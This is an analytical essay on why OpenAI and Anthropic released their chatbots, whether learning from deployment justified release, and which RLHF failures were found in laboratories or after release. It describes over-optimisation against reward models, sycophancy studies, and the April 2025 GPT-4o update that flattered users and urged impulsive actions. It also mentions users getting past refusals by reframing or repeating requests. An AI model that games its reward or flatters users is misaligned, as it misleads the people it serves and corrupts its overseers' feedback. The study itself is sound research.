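OpenAI listed ChatGPT's known faults, including that it sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, and explained why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer. Demonstrations could also mislead the model, because the best answer depends on what the model has learned, and the person writing the demonstration may know more. For example, if a trainer who knows the height of a church tower writes it down, a model that hasn't learned the height is trained to state a number confidently.

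ChatGPT was also long-winded, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. It could reply that it didn't know the answer to a question, then answer correctly when the user rephrased it. It usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking for clarification. It sometimes followed harmful instructions, and OpenAI expected its content filter to miss some unsafe text and block some harmless text.

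OpenAI had found these problems without the public's help, so it asked users to look for ones it didn't know about. They could report bad answers and mistakes by the content filter through the interface, and enter a contest for up to $500 in API credits. The idea came partly from bug bounties, which software companies pay to outsiders who find security flaws. OpenAI was particularly interested in harm that might occur when nobody was trying to cause it. Red-teamers are badly placed to find that kind of harm because they deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

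This question was more specific than the one OpenAI had asked in 2020, when it wanted to see what challenges would come up. OpenAI also had a way to collect answers from the first day, but it didn't say who would read the reports, or what users would have to find for it to withdraw ChatGPT. The arrangements cost OpenAI little, since contest winners could spend their credits only on its own services.

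OpenAI said lessons from deploying GPT-3 and Codex, a model that writes computer code, had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards. Its only example was that RLHF had reduced harmful and untruthful answers. This gives deployment rather too much credit, because OpenAI's researchers had developed RLHF before the company had any customers. Customers later contributed realistic prompts and examples of misuse.

OpenAI ended by promising to apply the lessons of this release when deploying more capable systems, the next of which, GPT-4, already existed.

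### How OpenAI decided to launch

OpenAI published these reasons after it had decided to launch ChatGPT, so they aren't conclusive evidence of why it did so. The earliest independent accounts appeared in February and March 2023, when participants' memories were fresh but ChatGPT was already famous.

Roose (2023), in the New York Times column *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, drew on anonymous accounts from current and former OpenAI employees. They said the company had spent 2022 preparing GPT-4, which it planned to release in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. In mid-November an executive unexpectedly told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks. Some leaders feared that a rival would upstage them by releasing one before GPT-4 came out. They also thought that quickly releasing a chatbot with an older model would bring in feedback for improving GPT-4. Staff updated an unreleased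 chatbot, and it went public 13 days later.

Roose's sources therefore gave both a commercial reason and a learning reason for the decision. The learning they described was about improving the next model in general, and Roose doesn't report anyone connecting it to safety. OpenAI declined to comment for his column.

A Forbes article from the same month, which Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, adds that OpenAI nearly didn't release the chatbot. Greg Brockman told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it." Altman and his colleagues had shelved it that autumn to concentrate on assistants for particular fields. They revived it in November, after those assistants failed to catch on inside the company and tools such as Stable Diffusion set off a boom in AI.

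If Forbes is right, a wish to learn from the public doesn't explain the timing, because OpenAI could have learned as much from a public chatbot in September as in November. By November it was disappointed with its alternatives and its competitors looked more threatening, but nobody has reported that it needed feedback more than before. The idea that OpenAI would learn from the release may still have made its executives more comfortable about releasing something unfinished.

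The policy staff described the launch differently. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (March 2023) that people there had viewed ChatGPT as a "research preview", meant to give a taste of a more polished version of a two-year-old technology and, more importantly, to iron out its flaws with feedback from the public. OpenAI's policy staff had also signed the March 2022 post on the lessons of deployment. They could have sincerely held this view while executives were watching competitors.

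According to later recollections in The Verge (2024), John Schulman, a co-founder whose team built ChatGPT, made the final decision to launch, and the team cancelled its Thanksgiving holiday to get it ready. About 50 people had tried the chatbot beforehand, and Nick Turley, who worked on the product, emailed each of them every day. About a tenth of the testers used it daily, and two, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

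A third-anniversary article, excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, gives Altman the main role. Some employees were nervous that OpenAI was rushing out an unfinished product, but he pressed on, hoping to beat a competitor and to see how ordinary people would use the company's AI. The two accounts agree that the launch was rushed, and they could both be true if Schulman set the date under pressure from Altman and others.

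Few people at OpenAI expected much from the launch. Willison (2023) quotes a report in The Atlantic, published a year later, that some employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people used it within five days. Business Insider quotes a post in which Brockman recalled that he had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4.

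The Atlantic also reported that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realise the launch had happened. If OpenAI had launched ChatGPT mainly to learn about safety, its safety staff would presumably have been waiting for the results. But some of them did take part, since OpenAI thanks both Agarwal and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, in the launch post.

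The board didn't know about the launch beforehand either. Helen Toner, then a director, said in 2024 that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Fortune (2024) reports the remark among her complaints that Altman withheld information. She gave the same account in a deposition for the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Robertson and Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, report that she hadn't been surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed.

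Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis isn't a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner also describes this lack of communication. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict doesn't help to explain the launch, because those claims concerned whether Altman and Brockman had turned OpenAI towards making money without Musk's knowledge.

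Toner and Zilis don't say why OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but their testimony suggests that the executives never had to defend their reasons to the directors before the launch.

### Time to adjust

By early February 2023 ChatGPT had more than 30 million users. Later that month, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman (2023) argued that a gradual transition to AGI would be better for society than a sudden one. Releasing systems one after another would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks themselves, adapt the economy and write regulations, all "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI would learn too, and so would face fewer situations in which it had only "one shot to get it right".

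OpenAI had talked about giving people time long before ChatGPT, though for a different purpose.

| Date | Document | How time to adjust comes in |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Update on GPT-2 | People get time to assess the smaller versions while OpenAI holds back the largest |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT launch post | OpenAI doesn't mention it |
| February 2023 | *Planning for AGI and beyond* | A main reason to deploy each new system |
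| April 2023 | *Our approach to AI safety* | OpenAI calls it crucial, alongside learning from use |
| March 2024 | Comment to the NTIA | Part of what "iterative deployment" means |

In 2019 OpenAI treated people's need for time to adapt as a reason to delay release, and Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the delay had taught people to be more suspicious of what they read. By 2023 OpenAI was using the same need as a reason to release. Both uses make sense, because people can't get used to a technology they haven't encountered, or to one that is replaced before they have adjusted. The argument therefore supports releasing a technology early and its successor slowly, and in 2023 OpenAI was stressing the early release.

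OpenAI probably didn't launch ChatGPT to help society adapt to AI. Staff who expected 100,000 users at most can't have thought they were introducing society to AI. The story of the bets comes from one employee, but it agrees with what Brockman and others remember, and with the launch post, in which OpenAI asked for feedback and didn't mention society. OpenAI had given the adaptation rationale before ChatGPT, but it seems to have applied it to ChatGPT only after the launch.

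In August 2022, Leike, Schulman and Wu had predicted a somewhat continuous transition to AGI. In his essay, Altman treated a gradual transition as something OpenAI could help bring about by releasing its systems as it built them. But he expected the final stages to go "pretty quickly", because AI might by then be speeding up its own development. Society would have the least time to adjust when the systems were most dangerous, and it isn't obvious how releasing chatbots in 2023 would help with that. His answer was that the companies building AGI should coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

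He acknowledged that deployment could do harm by helping malicious people, disrupting society or "accelerating an unsafe race". He said OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, but didn't say how anyone would recognise the shift. Three weeks earlier, Roose had reported that Google had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and was hurrying out its own AI products.

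Altman also reassured readers that a nonprofit governed OpenAI and could override its commercial interests, although the nonprofit's directors had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

### What OpenAI learned in time for GPT-4

In March 2022, OpenAI described what it had learned from its own API. In April 2023, it defended learning from deployment as a general principle, arguing that no company can learn everything in the laboratory because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system.

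It also said that it released new systems gradually, to "a steadily broadening group of people". That fairly describes the API, which had a waiting list for well over a year, but not ChatGPT, which went from about 50 testers to the general public in a day.

The April statement does contain good evidence that OpenAI learned something useful from ChatGPT. Users had flagged answers as incorrect, and OpenAI used this feedback as a main source of data for making GPT-4 more accurate. OpenAI said GPT-4 was 40 per cent more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. It didn't say how much of this improvement came from the flagged answers and how much from GPT-4 being a stronger model to begin with.

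OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after more than six months of work to make it safer, so the initial training must have ended by mid-September 2022. ChatGPT's users could therefore affect only the later adjustments, over about three and a half months. Even so, one release had changed the next system, which the staged release of GPT-2 could never have done. Roose's sources had also said that OpenAI's leaders wanted feedback for this purpose. However, the feedback concerned a fault that OpenAI already knew about and that any customer would want it to fix.

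OpenAI cited the six months as proof of its caution and said future systems might need longer. A delay against its commercial interest is better evidence of caution than anything OpenAI wrote about its motives. Roose's account supports the claim, since his sources described months of testing and fine-tuning before November. But the delay also gave rivals a chance to release something first, and by Roose's account OpenAI launched ChatGPT partly to get ahead of them. OpenAI could therefore have been careful with one model and hasty with another in the same month.

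Altman made both arguments to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, saying that people should get experience with these systems while they were still weak and imperfect. He also proposed that a government agency license the most capable models, which would have given someone outside OpenAI a say in when to release them.

The last restatement of this period came in OpenAI's comment to the NTIA in March 2024. It described how OpenAI and Microsoft had detected and disrupted hackers working for several governments, who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI pointed out that it couldn't have done this if it had published the models' weights, because the hackers would have run their own copies. Like any argument based on control over access, this is a reason to keep a released model on the company's servers, but not a reason to release it in the first place.

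### Anthropic's reasons for releasing Claude

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, about a year after training the first version. In one sentence of *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic explained that it did so because Claude's lead over the best publicly available systems had shrunk.

This is a reason to think that a release would do less harm than before, but not that it would do good. Anthropic had held Claude back to avoid speeding up a race, and once ChatGPT was out, holding it back achieved less. OpenAI had reasoned in much the same way about GPT-2 in November 2019, when other developers had already published larger models. Each company could use its competitors' releases as an excuse for its own, and each new release strengthened that excuse for the next company.

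Most of the essay defends building advanced models, which is a separate matter from releasing them. Anthropic gave four reasons why safety research needs them:

- Some of the most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, so that the developer needs less human feedback.
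- Researchers need to see how safety methods behave as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need large models to prove it.

A company could do all of this without releasing a model to the public. Anthropic said that constantly checking ideas against reality was usually crucial to progress, which sounds like the learning rationale, but it added that its evidence came mostly from "computational experiments", meaning training and evaluating models. Anthropic comes closer to arguing for release when it says in the essay that research isn't enough, and that a safety organisation also has to know how to build the latest findings into real systems quickly. A company could acquire that skill by running a product, but that is different from discovering safety problems through users.

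Anthropic was also franker than OpenAI about the limits of such evidence. It described optimistic scenarios, in which existing methods such as RLHF are largely sufficient, and pessimistic ones, in which nobody can control an AI much more capable than people. It warned that pessimistic scenarios "might look like optimistic scenarios" until very powerful systems exist. John Wentworth had made nearly the same objection to OpenAI the previous summer. Anthropic concluded that it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence to the contrary, which implies that a year of chatbots behaving well shouldn't reassure it much.

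Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, found the essay unpersuasive because Anthropic didn't discuss anyone's incentives. He wrote that its founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, so a claim that they would resist needed a much longer defence. He also wanted to know how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories. Anthropic had partly acknowledged these concerns, writing that it had to avoid accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies but also couldn't let excessive caution leave careful researchers far behind the frontier. It called this a balancing act and left readers to trust its judgement.

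A year later that judgement drew criticism. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises one critic's charge that Anthropic's leaders had repeatedly given investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. The company then released Claude 3 Opus, in March 2024, and later models that it described as advancing the frontier. In *Core views*, Anthropic had promised only to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", which rules out very little. But its stated reason for releasing Claude, that comparable models were already public, can't justify releasing a model better than all of them.

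### Making release depend on tests

In *Core views*, Anthropic said that it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It published these commitments in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time, including Claude. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree.

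Anthropic promised to test for such abilities as it trained more powerful models. It would not release a level 3 model if expert red-teamers could show that it posed a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, and it would pause training if its safeguards weren't ready. These commitments gave outsiders something to check, unlike OpenAI's promise to change its plans if the balance shifted, though Anthropic still ran the tests and judged the results.

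The policy also limits how far Anthropic can rely on release to learn about a model's dangers. It has to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon before the public can use it. For less serious dangers, Anthropic could release a model and see what happened. *Core views* had announced this idea six months earlier, so Anthropic does not appear to have invented it to suit a particular launch.

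Anthropic still believed it had to stay near the front after adopting the policy. In *The Checklist*, a later essay that uses the policy's levels to lay out a plan, an Anthropic researcher wrote that the company's safety work depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology". The plan's first task is to avoid falling behind.

### What RLHF was for and what its success cost

Paul Christiano led much of OpenAI's early work on human feedback and left the company in 2021. Eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared, he explained why he had done that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), a response to critics who thought the research had done more harm than good.

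He had never expected RLHF to solve alignment. It depends on people judging what a system does, and he expected problems when the work became too hard to judge, or when a system behaved well until it could do serious damage. He wanted to study ways around these problems, such as having AI systems help the human judges. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong with it later. RLHF, the basic version, had to work before anyone would take the harder problems seriously.

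This is a recollection, but the 2017 paper already gave safety as a reason for the research, and Christiano says he first wrote about the approach in 2015. His argument for experiments resembles the one in the InstructGPT paper. He wrote that people can argue about how RLHF will fail but learn more "by building the system and studying it", though he didn't say that anyone had to release the system.

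He did make a version of the adaptation argument a month before Altman's essay. He argued that if safety researchers refused to make AI more useful, people would keep underestimating it, and progress would be more abrupt when they realized what it could do. He thought most of the valuable safety work would happen once researchers had systems that were close to being dangerous, so it was better not to reach that point suddenly.

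Oliver Habryka objected in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which led to a long exchange about how much ChatGPT had sped up AI. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, because it had raised OpenAI's value and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF because he saw little other difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

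Christiano disagreed about RLHF's role. He thought ChatGPT impressed people because it was easy to use, OpenAI had trained it for conversation, and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. In his view, training on examples of good dialogue, without a reward model, would have had nearly the same effect. He defended the launch itself less strongly, saying that one could reasonably consider it "a really destructive decision by OpenAI".

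Part of the disagreement disappeared when Habryka explained that he was counting all investment in AI, which he put at between $200 billion and $500 billion for 2023. An extra $10 billion is then an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, and Christiano was happy to accept that. They converted it into time:

| | How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |

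Habryka's figure is higher because he thought this money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and because he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. He was more worried about the number of companies that had joined the race. Both figures are guesses by well-informed people, and neither person claimed they were more than that.

Habryka returned to the subject in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users. He had read a guess that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF, and he took its behaviour as a sign that companies couldn't sell a chatbot without RLHF. That would make RLHF more commercially valuable than Christiano had allowed, but the inference depends on the guess being right.

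If Christiano is right about RLHF, the research did little to speed up AI development, and most of the acceleration came from OpenAI's decision to release a chatbot to the public. Even by his estimate, the launch meant losing a few weeks of the time left to work on safety in return for what OpenAI learned from it. OpenAI has never published an estimate of what it gained.

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a July 2023 interview with Filan, Leike repeated his August 2022 warning that RLHF would not be enough to align AGI. OpenAI had just put him and Ilya Sutskever in charge of a new team meant to work out, within four years, how to align much more capable systems, using a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then.

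Leike also argued that a product can be a poor place to develop safety methods, because a chatbot that is better aligned but seems much less capable will struggle against its competitors. An AI system used inside the company for alignment research doesn't have to compete, so its developers can use safety measures that make it slower or weaker. If he is right, a company that learns mainly from its products will learn mostly about methods that don't reduce performance much.

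### Whether OpenAI's pace matched its reasons

Scott Alexander replied to Altman's essay in March 2023 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Alexander, 2023) compared the essay to a statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want as soon as climate change becomes a real threat. He thought it was a very good statement, but it included no plan to stop what the company was already doing.

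Alexander's main objection was that OpenAI was releasing systems too quickly for its own stated reasons. He argued that a company that wanted society to adjust gradually would release one system, wait until society had adapted and alignment researchers had learned all they could from it, and only then release another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February, and was about to announce GPT-4. Nobody thought society had adapted to any of them. Alexander thought OpenAI's approach was gradual only in that the company wasn't doing years of secret research and releasing the results all at once.

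Alexander argued that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning that they use up the time left before AI becomes dangerous. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected superintelligence around 2043 and now expected it in 2031. Alexander suspected that they had overreacted, but if the new forecast was right, alignment researchers had lost 12 of their 20 years.

He then tried to construct a better defence than OpenAI had given, guessing at the arguments its staff might have in mind.

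One argument is that careful AI companies should move quickly now and save their lead for later. Suppose they are two years ahead of the careless ones. Pausing just before AI becomes dangerous would give researchers two extra years with systems that can do real harm, which is worth much more than two extra years now to study how to stop chatbots from saying rude words.

Another reason to do the research early is to reduce the risk that an AI slightly smarter than people quickly becomes far smarter. If researchers have already discovered most of the efficient ways to train AI, further progress will require bigger computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. If they leave many discoveries unmade, a clever system could make them itself and become far more capable before anyone notices.

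The remaining argument is that a limited disaster might alarm people into acting. It would be better for such a disaster to happen five years before AI could kill everyone than five months before.

Alexander wasn't convinced. Several companies had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, so OpenAI hadn't kept its lead. The alignment researchers he had talked to said they already had plenty to study, and would rather understand existing models before the next ones came out. All three arguments also depend on companies that hurry now slowing down later, when their products will be worth more.

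OpenAI's best reply is that it waited more than six months before releasing GPT-4, and that it couldn't slow the whole industry by itself. In April it called for effective governance "at a global scale, so no one cuts corners to get ahead". Altman had already written that companies should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that the most advanced companies might eventually have to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models. He also argued that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models, so slowing down would set back safety work too.

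The reply is partly right. If rivals would have launched chatbots within a few months anyway, a longer pause by OpenAI would have gained little time. But OpenAI's leaders had hurried ChatGPT out partly because they feared such launches, and Google then hurried because of ChatGPT. The six months were also the time OpenAI took to test GPT-4, which has no particular connection with how long schools or governments needed to get used to ChatGPT.

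Alexander considered whether OpenAI was an ordinary company saying nice things to deflect criticism. He didn't want to believe it, and in the end he welcomed the essay. He asked OpenAI to state in advance what would make it change course, and set himself a reminder to check in March 2024.

By then both companies had written down test results that would make them hold a model back, Anthropic in its safety levels and OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's framework rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. In its NTIA comment, OpenAI said it would not deploy a model rated high or critical, or train a critical one, unless safeguards could bring the risk down to medium. Neither company's framework includes a test of whether society has adjusted to the previous model, although OpenAI was still giving that adjustment as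 a reason for releasing the next one.

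## Which failures of human-feedback training were found in the laboratory and which after release

By the end of 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised to test for the worst dangers before releasing a model, but OpenAI still held that it could discover many other problems only through use. Researchers have described the main failures of RLHF in dated papers, which makes it possible to check OpenAI's claim by asking who found each failure first and whether they needed the public to find it.

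Researchers found the earliest failures of human-feedback training in the laboratory. In 2019 OpenAI's researchers saw a summariser learn to copy and, after a sign error, a story-writing model learn to produce the worst text it could. In 2022 they noticed InstructGPT's evasive answers while using the model themselves. Researchers also first found two more serious failures, over-optimisation and flattery, in laboratories, though flattery later reappeared in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

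### Over-optimisation

If training pushes a language model too hard towards a high score from the reward model, the language model starts to produce strange answers that score higher than they should. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues showed this failure at OpenAI in September 2020, four months before the company offered customers any version of InstructGPT. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts. To test how far they could trust their reward model, they trained a series of models against an early version of it, varying the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Hired labellers then compared each model's summaries with those the posters had written.

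Labellers liked the summaries more after light training but less and less as training got heavier, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that labellers liked less.

The over-trained model summarised a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". For someone with a broken fridge, it wrote that the landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". Most of the published examples also contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and a misspelt plea for help. Presumably the reward model gave higher scores to summaries of Reddit posts that conveyed a problem and some urgency, and the language model learned to exaggerate both.

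Stiennon and colleagues also found evidence of a milder fault, the reward model's bias towards length. They asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model preferred the edited versions. When an edit shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 62.6 per cent of the time. OpenAI had this evidence two years before it listed long-windedness among ChatGPT's known faults.

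In October 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect more precisely in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring over-optimisation properly takes a huge number of human judgements, so they replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

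They did this with reinforcement learning and also with a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. If x is the square root of the drift from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy, the gold scores followed these curves:

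best-of-n: x(a − bx)

reinforcement learning: x(a − b log x)

The starting model scores zero. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 2.5 when x is 5 and falls back to zero when x is 10. Beyond that point, the answers are worse than the starting model's. The reinforcement learning curve also rises and then falls, peaking about 37 per cent of the way to the point where the score returns to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it still held for values up to 60,000.

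They suggest two causes. Scores contain some random error, so picking the answer with the highest score partly means picking one whose error raised its score. This makes the gains smaller than the proxy predicts, but under simple assumptions it wouldn't turn them into losses. The losses probably come from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers without limit, and the language model will produce absurdly long ones.

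The drift penalty, which was supposed to prevent this, did no more in the experiments than stopping the training early would have done. Larger proxies and more comparisons helped. In theory, collecting fresh comparisons during training also helps. If developers cover the same distance in k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts a final gold score higher by bx log k. This supports Anthropic's practice of updating its assistant every week, but the formula doesn't require the fresh comparisons to come from the public.

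Customers had contributed indirectly, since the gold model came from a project that trained on their prompts, but they could hardly have discovered the curve themselves. Finding where it turns down requires training models well past the point where they are any good, and no company would sell models like that.

Over-optimisation also occurs outside the 2022 set-up. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that use no reward model. Gao and colleagues pointed out a major limitation of their own experiment. It treated the gold model's judgement as the truth, so it could not show what happens when the human judges are wrong.

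### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. It can arise even when the reward model predicts human preferences accurately, because people like being agreed with.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested this failure in 2021, before anyone had measured it. She said that training on human judgements might exploit them, producing answers that appeal to the judges but are wrong.

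In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published a test in which a model reads a short description of a user who states an opinion, then answers a multiple-choice question on the same subject. For example, the user might be a conservative with firm views on the size of government, and the model would have to say whether it prefers a bigger or a smaller one. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), which reuses the questions, lists their sources as a survey of philosophers, a survey of language researchers and a political quiz from the Pew Research Center. An answer counts as flattering if it matches the user's stated view. With two options, a model that ignored the user would match about half the time.

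*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) summarises the results of Perez and colleagues. Sycophancy increased with model size, up to the largest model tested, which had 52 billion parameters. RLHF did not reduce it and sometimes increased it. Perez and colleagues published their paper a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, but the models they tested were Anthropic's own, and Anthropic had not yet released a model to the public.

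Wei and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, put the same questions to Google's PaLM models. Flattery rose by 19.8 per cent with the increase from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10 per cent with the increase to 540 billion. Training the smallest model to follow instructions, without any RLHF, raised it by 26 per cent. The researchers also tested questions with right answers. Nearly all the instruction-trained models disagreed that 1 + 1 = 956446, but they tended to agree when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who believed it.

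The researchers reduced the problem by training the models on made-up examples in which a claim's truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion. This took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model. Afterwards, the models repeated users' opinions between 4.7 and 10 per cent less often. By August 2023, laboratories had predicted flattery, measured it and found a partial remedy without consulting customers.

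It is less clear that RLHF causes the flattery. When an outsider ran the same kind of test on OpenAI's base models, they showed little or no flattery, and it did not increase with model size. Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in 15,000 of Anthropic's published comparisons. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and this was one of the best predictors of their choice. But they were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. When the researchers optimised answers against the reward model for Claude 2, some kinds of flattery increased and others decreased.

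Recent work has further weakened the case against human preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that they are not consistently more flattering than the example answers developers use in earlier training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that the answers people prefer are somewhat more validating on average, but often because the user was right. Human feedback can encourage flattery, but how much depends on who gives it and what it is about.

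Wei and colleagues remarked in a footnote that ChatGPT and Google's Bard had shown no significant flattery in preliminary tests. Two months later, Sharma and colleagues tried more natural conversations on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found flattery in all of them. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 by up to 27 per cent. Anthropic's researchers could run these tests on their competitors' models only because the competitors had released them, but a company can give researchers access without opening a model to everyone.

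### What ChatGPT's users found

After ChatGPT's launch, users quickly found ways around its refusals, mostly by disguising or reframing their requests, and shared these methods with one another. OpenAI had expected some of this, and workers paid by Anthropic had already got the company's own assistant to misbehave.

ChatGPT's users soon far outnumbered Anthropic's paid workers and were more varied, and many of them treated a refusal as a puzzle to solve. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a request a model nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of getting a useful answer, so someone can occasionally succeed just by repeating it.

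This is a reasonable example of learning from release, because OpenAI couldn't have hired enough people to invent what its users invented for free. It is also a biased way to learn, because people who get around a refusal for fun will post the trick online, while those who need it for a crime have good reason to keep it secret.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest failure of RLHF in public use came more than two years later, in an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were then using. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025. The new version praised users extravagantly and, more worryingly, agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that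 Altman called it "too sycophantic and annoying".

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users tend to press thumbs-up when ChatGPT agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

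This complicates the learning rationale, because user feedback is supposed to be the benefit of releasing a model, and here it probably helped cause the failure.

Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the update's behaviour, and the results looked good. It then ran an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on live users, and the small number of users who received the update liked it. But asking users which version they like can't detect a fault that consists of pleasing them. Sharma and colleagues had shown 18 months earlier that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

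OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process, though some of its researchers were working on related problems. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, not people asking for encouragement. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good metrics and released it.

OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged flattery and that some were more concerned about tone and style, but a New York Times investigation published later in 2025 gives a different account. In the version Khaleej Times carried, four employees say that users preferred the update, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder, summarising the investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone judged HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing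 it, but management approved it to increase engagement. If this is right, OpenAI's own staff had identified the problem before the public did.

OpenAI watched early reactions over the weekend and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and would add tests for flattery. It would give more weight to people's impressions from using a model, and in some cases let volunteers try an update first. It had said little about this update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates in future.

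By then flattery had already been in the research literature for more than two years. The release showed that this particular mixture of rewards produced a lot of it. A test for flattery might have shown this before launch, but that isn't certain, because Wei and colleagues had found little flattery in ChatGPT with the standard questions.

OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", something it had seen less of even a year earlier. OpenAI could have learned this from the conversations people were already having with the previous version, though not from laboratory work. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the same New York Times investigation, that in March Altman and other leaders had received many strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them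 as no person ever had. The evidence therefore came from having a public product, and the April update mainly added the outcry that made OpenAI act on it.

| Failure | First documented | Who exposed it | Was public release necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying instead of summarising | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Researchers checking labellers' choices | No |
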